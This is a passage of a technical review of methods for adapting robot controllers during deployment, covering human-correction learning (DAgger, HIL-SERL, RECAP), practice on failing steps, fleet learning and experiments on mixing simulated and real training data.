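Swift and MonoRace finish training their controllers before the race. Some laboratories continue training on the hardware, and two studies from 2026 describe controllers that adjust to new conditions as they run. Both studies tested their methods only on simulated robots, none of which were drones.

Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, tackle faulty sensors with an ensemble of neural networks. Each network receives a different random selection of the sensor readings, so a broken sensor misleads only some of them. Each proposes an action and a variance, which is larger when the network is less certain. The method combines the proposals one at a time:

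$$k_n = \frac{\bar\sigma^2_{n-1}}{\bar\sigma^2_{n-1}+\sigma^2_n}, \qquad \bar\mu_n = \bar\mu_{n-1} + k_n(\mu_n - \bar\mu_{n-1}),$$

where $\bar\mu_{n-1}$ and $\bar\sigma^2_{n-1}$ are the combined action and variance so far, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma^2_n$ come from the next network. If the first network proposes 0.4 with a variance of 0.01 and the second proposes 1.0 with a variance of 0.09, $k$ is 0.1 and the combined action is 0.46.

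After every step, the method trains all the networks towards the combined action, giving more weight to the uncertain ones. In this example, the weight is 0.59 for the first network and 0.97 for the second. The ensemble produces its own training labels, but a person's action can replace the label when someone is available.

Lemmel and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot. A constant error in one leg-angle sensor stopped it from walking. During 100 episodes of adaptation, ensembles whose networks received an average of 50% or 70% of the readings recovered almost all of their original performance. An ensemble whose networks received every reading didn't recover, and neither did any ensemble without further training. When a sensor failed completely, the recovery was only partial. In another test, a simulated two-legged runner travelled further with adaptation than without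 it as sensor noise gradually increased.

A hundred episodes would be far too many for a racing drone if the early ones ended in crashes. The method also relies on the misled networks being uncertain, because the other networks would learn from any confident mistakes. Lemmel and colleagues haven't tested several faults at once or faults that depend on the robot's own actions, such as the bad accelerometer readings that hard turns caused in MonoRace.

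Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker (2026), in *Planning for Change*, combine a learned controller with *extremum seeking*, a method that finds good actions by making small, rapid variations. Their simulated robot arm has to push a block to a target. The learned controller moves the arm to the block, and extremum seeking takes over once they touch. It sets each direction of movement to

$$a_i = \Delta t\,\sqrt{\alpha\omega_i}\,\cos(\omega_i t + kJ),$$

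where $J$ is mainly the distance from the block to the target, $\omega_i$ is a different frequency for each direction, and $\Delta t$, $\alpha$ and $k$ are fixed settings. The cosine makes the arm move back and forth. While the block is getting closer, $J$ falls and slows the cosine's progress through its cycle, so the helpful movement lasts longer. While the block is moving away, $J$ rises and the harmful movement ends sooner. Over many cycles, the block drifts towards the target without the controller having any model of friction.

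Saxena and colleagues trained the learned controller on a table with a friction coefficient of 1.0 and tested it on one with patches of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The learned controller alone lost contact with the block on the roughest patch. Extremum seeking alone pushed the block off the table because it had no good starting direction. The two together moved the block to the target and also followed moving targets that the learned controller couldn't. Saxena and colleagues show this with individual runs and don't give success rates.

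They also prove that the block gets close to the target within a finite time if the push is strong enough to overcome the friction and the target's movement. The proof assumes that the arm keeps pushing the block. If the arm loses contact, the current version cannot switch back to the learned controller. A drone would need a different signal for the handover because it has no equivalent moment of contact. The rapid variations could also be risky close to a gate.

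### When the recorded flights no longer apply

Swift's corrections should be accurate on the course where Kaufmann and colleagues measured them, with the same drone and similar lighting. Each correction fails differently farther from the recorded flights. The motion correction always averages the five most similar recorded moments, even if none is similar. The Gaussian processes give less weight to recordings from more distant states. With their standard similarity formula, $e^{-d^2/2}$, a recording at distance $d = 1$ has a similarity of 61%, and one at $d = 3$ has about 1%. At greater distances, the predicted error returns to its default average, normally zero, with a wide range of possible errors around it. The controller therefore still encounters large errors during training, but their size and pattern are mostly guesswork.

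Rare events can make the corrections wrong even when the drone's state closely matches the recordings. Suppose a propeller chips and loses a fifth of its lift, but the drone's position, speed and commanded thrust are the same as in the recordings. The motion correction depends only on the state and the thrust, so it would add the error of an undamaged drone, about 1 m/s² in the earlier example, when the real error is much larger. The calculation would not reveal the problem, because the five recorded moments are close matches. Randomly weakening individual propellers in training could prepare the controller for some of this damage, but would probably make the drone somewhat slower. Measuring the error would require flying a drone with a chipped propeller under the tracking cameras.

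## Robot arms: learning from human corrections during real work

A robot arm that drops a sock can usually pick it up again, so engineers can let it make mistakes on the real task while a person watches and corrects them. The boiler and cooling operators in earlier sections could also overrule a controller, but nobody used their decisions as training data. Several robotics teams do train on human corrections, and one has compared results with and without them.

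### Why demonstrations are not enough

Engineers usually teach a robot arm by steering it through the task by remote control and training a network to copy the recorded actions. A skilled operator rarely catches a plug on the edge of its socket, so the recordings seldom show how to free one. The network's own small errors will sooner or later catch the plug there, which is an example of policy-induced shift, and the network will have few or no examples of how to recover.

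Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

1. An expert performs the task, and the controller learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The controller performs the task, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
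3. The controller retrains on these labels together with all the earlier data.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineers keep the version that does best on a validation test.

As the first section explained, the possible extra cost of only copying demonstrations grows as $T^2\epsilon$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states the expert visits, while DAgger's grows only in proportion to $T$. DAgger's full guarantee has an extra condition. Let $J$ be the total cost of the task, where each step costs at most 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. Then

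$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

$\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any one controller of the chosen type could achieve over the states from all the rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The new quantity, $u$, is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately.

A 30-second task with ten decisions a second has 300 steps. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound for copying allows an extra cost of 90. If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 5, DAgger's bound allows 1.5 plus the constant. But if one mistake can break the part and ruin the rest of the task, $u$ may be close to 300, and DAgger's bound is no better than the one for copying. The argument for DAgger therefore depends on *recoverability*. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) discusses a stricter version, in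 which recovery takes a single step, and says this is often a very strong requirement.

The guarantee also requires many rounds of training and an expert who labels correctly. $\epsilon_N$ may well be higher than $\epsilon$, because the controller has to learn what to do in a wider range of states.

### Takeovers instead of constant labels

Labelling every state is hard for people. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) point out that an expert who suggests steering commands without controlling the car doesn't experience the effects of those commands, so the expert tends to respond late and then overcorrect. The expert also has to label many states that a good controller would never reach.

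Watching and taking over only when necessary is more natural for the expert. The method *HG-DAgger* works this way, training the controller to copy what the expert did during each takeover and discarding the parts of the run when the robot was in control.

Spencer and colleagues' method, *Expert Intervention Learning*, uses those parts too. If the supervisor doesn't take over, the robot's actions were presumably good enough. If the supervisor does, the actions just before the takeover were probably bad. The method learns a score $Q(s,a)$, which is a cost here, so lower is better, and trains it to satisfy three conditions:

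- $Q(s,a) \le B$ for actions that the supervisor let pass, where $B$ is a fixed threshold.
- $Q(s,a) > B$ for the robot's last few actions before a takeover.
- $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$ for each action $a$ that the supervisor took and every alternative $a'$.

Suppose a robot car drives for 50 steps before the supervisor takes over for 10. If the method counts the last 15 of the robot's steps as bad, it gets 35 examples of acceptable driving, 15 of bad driving and 10 demonstrations. HG-DAgger would get only the 10 demonstrations.

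In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) tested this on a real one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp corner. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the car reliably avoided collisions, and how jerky its steering was after 24 training runs.

| Method | Steps driven by the person | All steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
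| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Copying demonstrations never produced a controller that avoided collisions. HG-DAgger produced one soonest, but its car weaved, probably because most of its training data showed a person swerving away from a wall. Spencer and colleagues also prove that a controller can copy recoveries perfectly and still get into trouble as often as before, because HG-DAgger's training objective doesn't reward staying out of trouble. Learning from the periods when the supervisor didn't intervene made the steering smoother but required more driving.

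### HIL-SERL: corrections inside reinforcement learning

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses human takeovers to help a robot arm explore and a reward to determine which actions are good.

An operator first spends about five minutes steering the arm to collect roughly 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task. A classifier trained on these examples uses the camera images to assign a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The operator next records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The arm then practises by itself while the operator watches, ready to take over with a 3D mouse.

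The system keeps two stores of data. Demonstrations go into one, the robot's own actions into the other, and corrections into both. Each training batch takes half its samples from each store, which gives human actions much more weight. If the demonstration store holds 3,000 steps and the other holds 30,000, a correction is sampled 11 times as often as an action the robot chose itself.

The controller learns a value function from all the data and shifts towards the actions with the highest values, rather than just copying the corrections, so it can outperform the person who made them. It also learns to work faster, because later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward of 1 for success is worth 0.61 at the start if it comes after 50 steps, and 0.37 if it comes after 100.

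Luo, Xu and colleagues used HIL-SERL to train controllers for 12 tasks, including inserting memory cards, assembling parts of a shelf and fitting a car dashboard with two arms. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for fitting a timing belt, which took six. A person had to be present throughout, so the human work took roughly as long. Every controller succeeded in all 100 of its test trials, though that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Imitation learning, mostly HG-DAgger with the same number of practice runs and a similar number of corrections, had an average success rate of 49.7%. Its successful runs took 9.6 seconds on average, against 5.4 for HIL-SERL.

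That comparison shows that reinforcement learning makes better use of corrections than imitation does. To find out whether the corrections were needed at all, the team removed them on three tasks and supplied 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30:

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
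| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The memory card and dashboard results are the most direct evidence in the cases so far that human corrections improve a controller. Even ten times as many demonstrations couldn't replace the corrections. On the dashboard task, reinforcement learning without corrections never succeeded, while imitation with corrections succeeded 41% of the time, so the corrections evidently led the robot to successes it couldn't find by itself. Flipping is a poor test of corrections because the movement is hard to interrupt and the full system may have used few or none.

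Luo, Xu and colleagues say that they varied the test conditions only moderately and did not test the controllers in unstructured surroundings. When people moved the motherboard during an insertion or forced the grippers open, the robots often recovered by trying again or regrasping, but the researchers give these recoveries as examples, without success rates.

### RECAP: labelling good and bad actions

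HIL-SERL trains a new controller for each task. The company Physical Intelligence instead starts from a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes *RECAP*, a method for improving such a model. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of the specific task. After that, robots attempt the task, and an operator takes over in some attempts.

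A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, plus a large penalty at the end if the attempt fails. A second network, the value function, learns from these outcomes to predict the total future reward from the camera images. For an attempt that will succeed, that total is minus the number of steps left.

RECAP then checks whether each action did better than expected. It calculates the *advantage*,

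$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $V$ is the value function and $N$ is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the value function predicts 500 more steps when a robot starts to fold a sleeve. If it predicts 420 a second later, the robot has saved 80 steps at a cost of 50, and the advantage is +30. If it predicts 480, the advantage is −30.

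Actions above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts count as positive. The model trains on all the actions, with the label as an input, and engineers set the label to "positive" when they put the robot to work. Failed attempts are therefore still useful for training, because the model learns to associate their bad actions with the "negative" label.

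The value function learns from observed outcomes, not from the highest estimated value among untried actions, so it avoids the main cause of overrated actions in offline training. RECAP labels every human correction as positive regardless of the value function's estimate, which Amin and colleagues justify by assuming that experts always correct well.

### What RECAP achieved, and how much was due to corrections

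The team measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The table compares the final model with one trained only on demonstrations of the task. For the boxes and T-shirts, it instead shows the change over two rounds of practice.

| Task | Attempts without takeovers | Attempts with takeovers | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round | none | up 50% |
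| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | more than doubled |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | more than doubled |
| Assembling boxes | 600 per round | 360 per round | doubled |

Failures also fell by about half on varied laundry and espresso. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The box assembly robots got slower after the first round and improved only after the second, so results from a single round of practice can be misleading.

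The practice required considerable human effort, because people had to judge every result and reset the equipment. An espresso counted as a success only if the robot finished it within 200 seconds. If all 843 practice attempts had run to that limit, they would have taken about 47 robot-hours.

Amin and colleagues didn't train any task both with and without corrections, so their results can't separate the effect of corrections from that of practice. In the table, throughput doubled with corrections and rose by only half with practice alone, but the T-shirt task, which used practice alone, was already close to its maximum success rate and had less room to improve. The T-shirt result does show that a robot can improve from its own attempts and success labels alone.

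The paper is inconsistent about whether another experiment also ran without corrections. The team set out to stop a robot from folding a shirt with its collar facing down, and reached a 97% success rate. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any takeovers, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment.

Amin and colleagues see corrections as limited. A takeover interrupts the task, operators vary in quality, and corrections can't easily improve subtle things such as overall speed. On the T-shirt task, useful corrections became hard to give once the robot was almost as fast as the person who had demonstrated it. The team therefore uses takeovers to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it hasn't found, and relies on the robot's own practice for the rest.

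### Practising only what fails

Much of the work in 2026 aims to reduce human effort. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, noticed that a pretrained robot often performs most of a long task well but keeps failing at one or two steps. If three steps have success rates of 95%, 50% and 60%, the robot completes the whole task only 28.5% of the time. In more than half its attempts, it fails before reaching the third step, so practising the whole task is a slow way to learn.

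Their method, *PARTS*, leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains a small extra network for each difficult step. This network adjusts the model's action:

$$a = \bar a + B \odot M \odot u.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the action from the pretrained model and $u$ is the adjustment, with each component between −1 and 1. The mask $M$ selects which parts of the action may change, $B$ limits the size of the change, and $\odot$ means multiplying component by component. For example, if the model sets the gripper opening to 20 millimetres, a limit of 5 millimetres and a $u$ of −0.6 reduce it to 17 millimetres. The limit keeps a poorly trained adjustment from doing much harm, but it also prevents PARTS from learning a completely different way of doing the step.

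People identify the difficult steps, define what counts as success, and give a few demonstrations. The AI models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra then write ordinary programs that switch the extra networks on and off, check whether each attempt succeeded, and reset the scene where possible. Nobody corrects the robot's movements during practice.

After 29 minutes of practice, a single-arm robot that moves a cable from one router to another raised its success rate from 50% to 95%. After 17 minutes, a two-armed robot sorted 82% of its Lego bricks before the deadline, up from 54%. Su and colleagues also report that success on the two-armed tasks rose from 32% to 61%. This seems to be the average of the Lego score and the success rate for putting two earbuds in their case, which would mean that the earbud rate rose from 10% to 40%, consistent with the fourfold improvement they describe. Each result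 comes from 20 test attempts, so the true earbud rate after training could be from about 20% to 64%.

PARTS beat three other reinforcement-learning methods when all had the same amount of robot time. However, Su and colleagues ran those three without corrective takeovers, which are part of the published procedure for one and optional for another. The comparison is a fair test of learning without corrections, but it doesn't show whether PARTS would beat a method that uses human corrections.

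Practising one step in isolation also created a distribution shift. To save time, the team restarted the earbud insertions from nearly the same position each time, while in the full task the case ended up at varying angles. To counter this, they periodically trained a new network on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failures, then practised again. Without this retraining, the success rate fell.

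### Automatic corrections and robot fleets

Software can also take over some of the supervisor's work. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a system that detects when the estimated value of the situation is falling and retrieves a suitable recovery movement. On five tasks, it needed 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and raised average success by 8.6%. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trained robots on five tasks in 29 to 131 minutes each. On some of these, automatic help alone stopped producing new successes, and a person still had to step in. In one failure, the robot missed the object but carried on with the transport movement. There may also be better ways to use corrections than HIL-SERL's. *ReF-HIL* (2026) proposes training the value function around the actions that people chose, and compares this with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five more tasks.

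Many robots can also share experience. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, made tea and mixed cocktails, among other tasks. The model trains on older data and the fleet's new attempts, including occasional human takeovers, while the robots keep working. Average success over eight tasks reached 95%, usually after a few hours of robot time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the idea to as many as 96 robots and adds no expert corrections during the process.

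Fleets are attractive for learning about rare events because a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours on one robot will occur about every ten hours across a fleet of 96. It is less certain that the fleet can learn from the fault, because the robots may all fail in the same way and one supervisor can't watch 96 of them.

We can't learn much about long deployments from these results. The most impressive endurance result is still from RECAP, whose espresso robot ran for 13 hours. Amin and colleagues also had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours nonstop. These runs show that the trained models are robust enough for a day's work. But grippers wear and cameras shift over weeks or months. Testing whether corrections can compensate for those changes would take a much longer trial, ideally with an uncorrected robot working alongside for comparison.

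### Late, inconsistent and missing corrections

The methods handle late takeovers differently. Expert Intervention Learning counts a fixed number of steps before the takeover as bad, so that number has to suit the robot and the person. RECAP can mark the mistake as negative whenever it happened, provided the value function detects it. HIL-SERL relies on its value function to identify which action caused the trouble. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that finish the task in HIL-SERL, because these make the value function too optimistic. It probably learns to rate the robot's position before the takeover highly, even though only the person could have succeeded from there.

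Supervisors also differ in how readily they step in. Spencer and colleagues varied this in a driving simulation, using a program as the expert. An expert that took over too readily kept the car from making informative mistakes, and one that rarely took over gave it too little to learn from. In another simulation, the expert judged similar-looking situations inconsistently. Both intervention methods learned quickly at first but stopped improving at a lower level.

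RECAP seems particularly vulnerable to bad corrections because it labels every correction as positive. HIL-SERL gives corrections extra weight, but it can still learn from the reward when a correction didn't work. This comparison is a guess based on the two designs, since the teams used different robots and tasks and neither deliberately tested its system with bad corrections.

Some movements are too fast for a person to correct. In one HIL-SERL task, the robot had to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. A person can't usefully intervene once the whip is moving, so the team replaced live corrections with 30 demonstrations. The robot still succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 8% for imitation alone. Corrections are evidently unnecessary when the robot can safely repeat a short movement many times and see each result. Learning would be much harder if a fast, failed attempt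 destroyed something.

Slow deterioration is difficult for the opposite reason. If a worn gripper makes a robot 1% slower every day, no single attempt looks wrong, but after 30 days the task takes 35% longer. A supervisor who has got used to the new pace won't take over, and Expert Intervention Learning would treat the lack of intervention as approval. RECAP's reward counts every step, so its records would show the slowdown even if nobody noticed it. But they would show how to compensate for the wear only if some of the robot's attempts happened to do so.

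Rare events may not occur while a person is watching the robot. HIL-SERL's robot took about 7 seconds to pick up and insert a USB plug, and trained for 2.5 hours. Even if it had worked at that speed throughout, it would have made only about 1,300 attempts, so a fault that affects one attempt in 10,000 would have had at most a 13% chance of appearing.

### Robots that request help

A robot that requests help when needed would free the supervisor from watching all the time. Researchers have tried several triggers for these requests, such as low confidence, disagreement between networks, and situations unlike the training data. Spencer and colleagues object that sudden requests for a few steps of control tire people and can make the robot's movement unstable. PARTS avoids this by requesting a judgement instead of an action. When its program can't classify an attempt as a success or a failure,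 a person does. Someone also has to be free to answer the requests, as Waymo found when a power cut led many of its taxis to request confirmation at once.

The problem is harder when a robot doesn't request help because it detects nothing unusual. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), studies whether requests for help can prevent *goal misgeneralization*. This happens when a controller learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in use.

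For example, a robot might be trained to put faulty parts in a red bin that always stands on the left during training. If it learns to use the left-hand bin regardless of colour, it will put every faulty part in the wrong bin after a cleaner swaps them. Everything in the scene still looks familiar, so a test for unfamiliar images may not detect the problem, and several networks trained on the same data could all choose the wrong bin. The robot would carry on without requesting help, and its mistakes would enter the records as ordinary work unless the reward system checked the bin's colour.

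Random inspections can catch problems that the robot doesn't detect. If a person checked 1% of attempts, they would find the swapped bins after about 100 attempts on average. But they would see a fault that affects one attempt in 10,000 only about once per million attempts.

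## Laboratory tests of how much simulated data to mix in

Most of the teams described so far chose one mixture of data, so their results can't show whether another would have worked better. Some robotics laboratories have tested this directly by keeping the robot and the task the same, changing the share of simulated data, and counting successes. The share that worked best ranged from almost all simulated data to none by the end of training, depending on the task, the amount of real data and the learning method.

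### Pushing a block across a table

*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* describes over 800 trials on a real robot arm at MIT. The arm uses an upright rod to push a T-shaped block to a marked position, with one camera above the table and another on its wrist to guide it. The controllers learned by imitating both real demonstrations, which a person recorded by steering the arm, and simulated ones, which planning software generated.

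The team combined 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones. For each combination, they tried simulated shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, plus the share that results from pooling all the demonstrations. They tested each controller in 20 trials.

| Real demonstrations | Simulated share if pooled with 500 or 2,000 | Successes, real data only | Successes, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
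| 10 | 98% or 99.5% | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 91% or 97.6% | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 77% or 93% | 20 of 20 | no improvement possible |

With 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture of real and simulated data beat real data alone. The mixing ratio mattered most with only 10 real demonstrations, and it mattered less with 2,000 simulated demonstrations than with 500. Success dropped abruptly as the share of real data approached zero, so even a small amount of real data helped a lot.

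Twenty trials are enough to distinguish 2 successes from 14, but not to rank similar shares of simulated data. A controller with 14 successes could have a true success rate between about 46% and 88%. The team therefore repeated the experiment with a second simulator in place of the real robot, which allowed 200 trials per controller. The second simulator had different lighting and more realistic physics than the first, which produced the simulated training data. As the number of demonstrations from the first simulator rose from 100 to 4,000, the gains levelled off. Only more demonstrations from the second simulator raised the maximum success rate.

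The team also fitted a formula to the controllers' average squared error in predicting actions:

$$\text{error} \propto N_{\text{sim}}^{-0.285}\; N_{\text{real}}^{-0.587}.$$

Here $N_{\text{sim}}$ and $N_{\text{real}}$ are the numbers of demonstrations from the training simulator and the stand-in. Doubling the simulated set cuts the error by 18%, and doubling the "real" set cuts it by 33%. Adding simulated data can still be more practical, because software can generate 2,000 more demonstrations, whereas a person has to record every real one.

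Mixing also worked better than training on simulated data first and real data afterwards. An extra round of training on real data after mixing did not consistently improve results.

### Which mismatches do the most harm

The stand-in also let the team introduce errors into the training simulator one at a time, by changing the colours, the camera angle, the block's centre of mass, the target position or the shape of the object. Errors in the task and the physics did the most harm, and a shift in the average colours did the least. This ranking is approximate, because there is no common scale for comparing a camera rotated by 11 degrees with a centre of mass 3 centimetres off.

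The training simulator used a simplified model of pushing that ignores momentum. Replacing it with the stand-in's physics raised the success rate by 15.5%. Moving the centre of mass increasingly far from its true position made less difference, so the first departure from correct physics reduced the success rate the most.

Surprisingly, success fell slightly when the simulated images matched the stand-in's perfectly. The team's explanation is that the simulation and the stand-in required different pushes, and the controller could no longer tell which one it was controlling. Two further tests support this explanation. Labeling every sample with its source restored the lost performance, and identical images helped when the physics matched as well.

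In the first section's example of the mixed loss, the controller learned −90 for an afternoon worth −100 because the network could not distinguish real samples from simulated ones. If each sample were labeled as real or simulated, the network could learn a separate value for each source, and the controller could use the value learned from real data. A label helps less with a chiller failure that is missing from the live data, because the network would have to extrapolate how a real failure differs from the simulated ones.

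The pushing robot seems to have relied mostly on real demonstrations and used simulated ones to fill the gaps. The team compared each of one controller's actions with the most similar demonstrations. In a real-world run, most of the matches were real, although simulated demonstrations outnumbered real ones by ten to one. The simulated demonstrations mainly helped where real ones were missing, which would explain why adding more of them eventually stopped helping.

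### When a 99% simulated share worked best

Maddukuri and colleagues varied the share of simulated data in the training mix for a humanoid robot that moves a cup from a plate to the table. With 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, a 99% share worked best, with a 95% success rate. A 50% share did worse, and at shares of 99.5% to 99.9% the success rate fell to as low as 60%.

A likely reason is how often training repeats each real demonstration. When simulated data makes up 50% of the mix, training uses each real demonstration 50 times as often as each simulated one, so the network may memorise the 20 real examples. At 99%, it uses each real one about half as often as each simulated one, and at 99.9% only a twentieth as often. The best share should therefore depend on the size of both datasets, so a figure of 99% is hard to interpret without knowing those sizes.

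Across six tasks on two robots, the average success rate rose from 45% with real data alone to 83% with simulated data added. Much of the gain came from one task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. The average for the other five tasks rose from 52% to 80%.

Simulated data also helped with objects and positions that the real demonstrations didn't include:

| Test | Real data only | With simulated data |
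|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, unfamiliar objects | 33% | 50% |
| Humanoid, unfamiliar objects | 10% | 80% |
| Robot arm, unfamiliar positions | 11% | 28% |
| Humanoid, unfamiliar positions | 43% | 100% |

These are input shifts, and the simulated demonstrations covered a wide range of objects and positions. The demonstrations were most useful when the simulated camera had roughly the same view as the real one. Without this alignment, success fell from 95% to 70% on the cup task and from 67% to 56% on a kitchen task.

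The pushing experiments emphasized physics more. This may be because a cup in a closed gripper moves with the hand, while a pushed block slides and turns according to friction. The MIT team expected inaccurate physics to matter less in tasks with a firm grasp.

Both teams trained their controllers by imitation, so there was no value function through which the simulator's errors could spread. Their results show how much a network can learn from imperfect examples, but not how much simulated data a reinforcement-learning controller can tolerate.

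### RL-Co: practising in simulation while copying real demonstrations

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, add reinforcement learning to this kind of mixture. Their method, *RL-Co*, starts from a pretrained vision-language-action model, as RECAP does. The model first imitates a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. It then practises the task in the simulator by trial and error, while it continues to imitate the real demonstrations:

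$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \beta\, L_{\text{real}}.$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the model earns more reward in simulation, $L_{\text{real}}$ is its error in copying the real demonstrations, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. $L_{\text{real}}$ is meant to keep the model from forgetting how to work in the real world. No reinforcement learning takes place on the real robot.

Shi and colleagues tested RL-Co with two pretrained models and four tasks, using 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. The success rates on the real robot for one of the models, π0.5, were:

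| Task | Imitating real data only | Imitating the mixture | RL-Co |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting an object in a bowl | 72% | 69% | 81% |
| Pushing the cube named in the instruction | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Opening a drawer | 0% | 10% | 65% |
| Closing a drawer | 35% | 95% | 100% |

With the other model, OpenVLA, the average success rate rose from 9% with real data to 40% with the mixture and 64% with RL-Co. Each result comes from a single trained model, and each drawer figure from only 20 trials. The improvement in opening the drawer is too large to attribute to chance in the trials, but the smaller differences are less certain.

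Shi and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from better simulated data rather than practice, since trial and error eventually produces better examples than the original demonstrations. They trained a controller in simulation by reinforcement learning, recorded its behaviour, and had π0.5 imitate those recordings together with the real demonstrations. Success at opening the drawer rose from 10% to 20%, far below RL-Co's 65%. On the bowl task, the same approach reached 75%, close to RL-Co's 81%. Practice therefore seems to matter much more for some tasks than for others.

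The team used the bowl task to test the models in unfamiliar conditions. In one test the robot had to handle new kinds of objects, and in another its gripper started 5 centimetres out of place and rotated by 30 degrees. The success rate fell sharply for the model trained only on real data, less for the one trained by imitation on the mix of real and simulated data, and least for RL-Co.

Both real and simulated demonstrations were necessary. Without real demonstrations in either stage, success on the bowl task was 6%. A model that had imitated only real demonstrations had made almost no progress after more than three million steps of practice in the simulator.

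The best share of simulated data for the imitation stage depended on the task. On the bowl task, where real data alone worked well, adding more simulated data could lower success. For opening the drawer, an intermediate share was best. With π0.5, the team used 50% simulated data on the bowl task and 95% to 98% on the others, but with OpenVLA it used 50% on every task.

RL-Co also saved human work. With 20 real demonstrations, it opened the drawer more often than a model trained to imitate 200. Recording 200 demonstrations took about two working days. Building the simulator, which served all four tasks, took one day. Generating data and training the model for the drawer then took about 11 hours of computer time.

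### Half stored data, half new

RL-Co uses real data only for imitation. Reinforcement learning on a real robot raises the question of how to combine stored data with the robot's new experience. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) drew half of every training batch from stored data and half from new experience.

Their method, *RLPD*, helped make this rule a common default, although they trace a similar scheme to 2012. The robot-training software *SERL* (2024) builds on RLPD, and HIL-SERL also uses half-and-half batches. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the rule in its version of RLPD.

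Sampling equally from stored and new data gives each new sample much more weight at first. With a million stored samples and 1,000 new ones, training uses each new sample 1,000 times as often as each stored one. Once the robot has gathered 100,000 new samples, the ratio falls to 10.

The rule wasn't enough by itself. On difficult tasks, the value function gave higher and higher estimates to untried actions until training broke down. Ball and colleagues fixed this with *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. The estimate then has a limit that holds even for actions far from the data:

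$$|Q(s,a)| \le \lVert w \rVert,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights in the network's last layer. Unlike many of the defences in the first section, this doesn't force the controller to stay close to recorded actions. It can still try an overrated action and learn from the result. With these and a few other changes, RLPD scored up to 2.5 times as high as earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

RLPD's success doesn't mean that half the data should be simulated, because Ball and colleagues assume that the stored and new data come from the same system. The stored half may therefore contain poor decisions but not inaccurate physics. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises the half-and-half rule for ignoring how useful each sample is, and proposes selecting samples actively. AutoScale similarly uses test results to choose driving scenes.

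### The downward spiral

Errors in stored simulated data can cause a controller to get worse as it learns on the real machine. As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*. They did more than 100 training runs with an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot that follows joystick commands, and a remote-controlled car that has to park quickly. Each controller learned first in simulation and then on the real robot.

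The simulation-trained arm usually found the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its parking place. Further learning should have fixed such faults, but with standard settings it often made the controllers worse. The researchers call this a *downward spiral*:

1. The value function has learned from the simulator's physics, so some of its estimates are wrong for the real robot.
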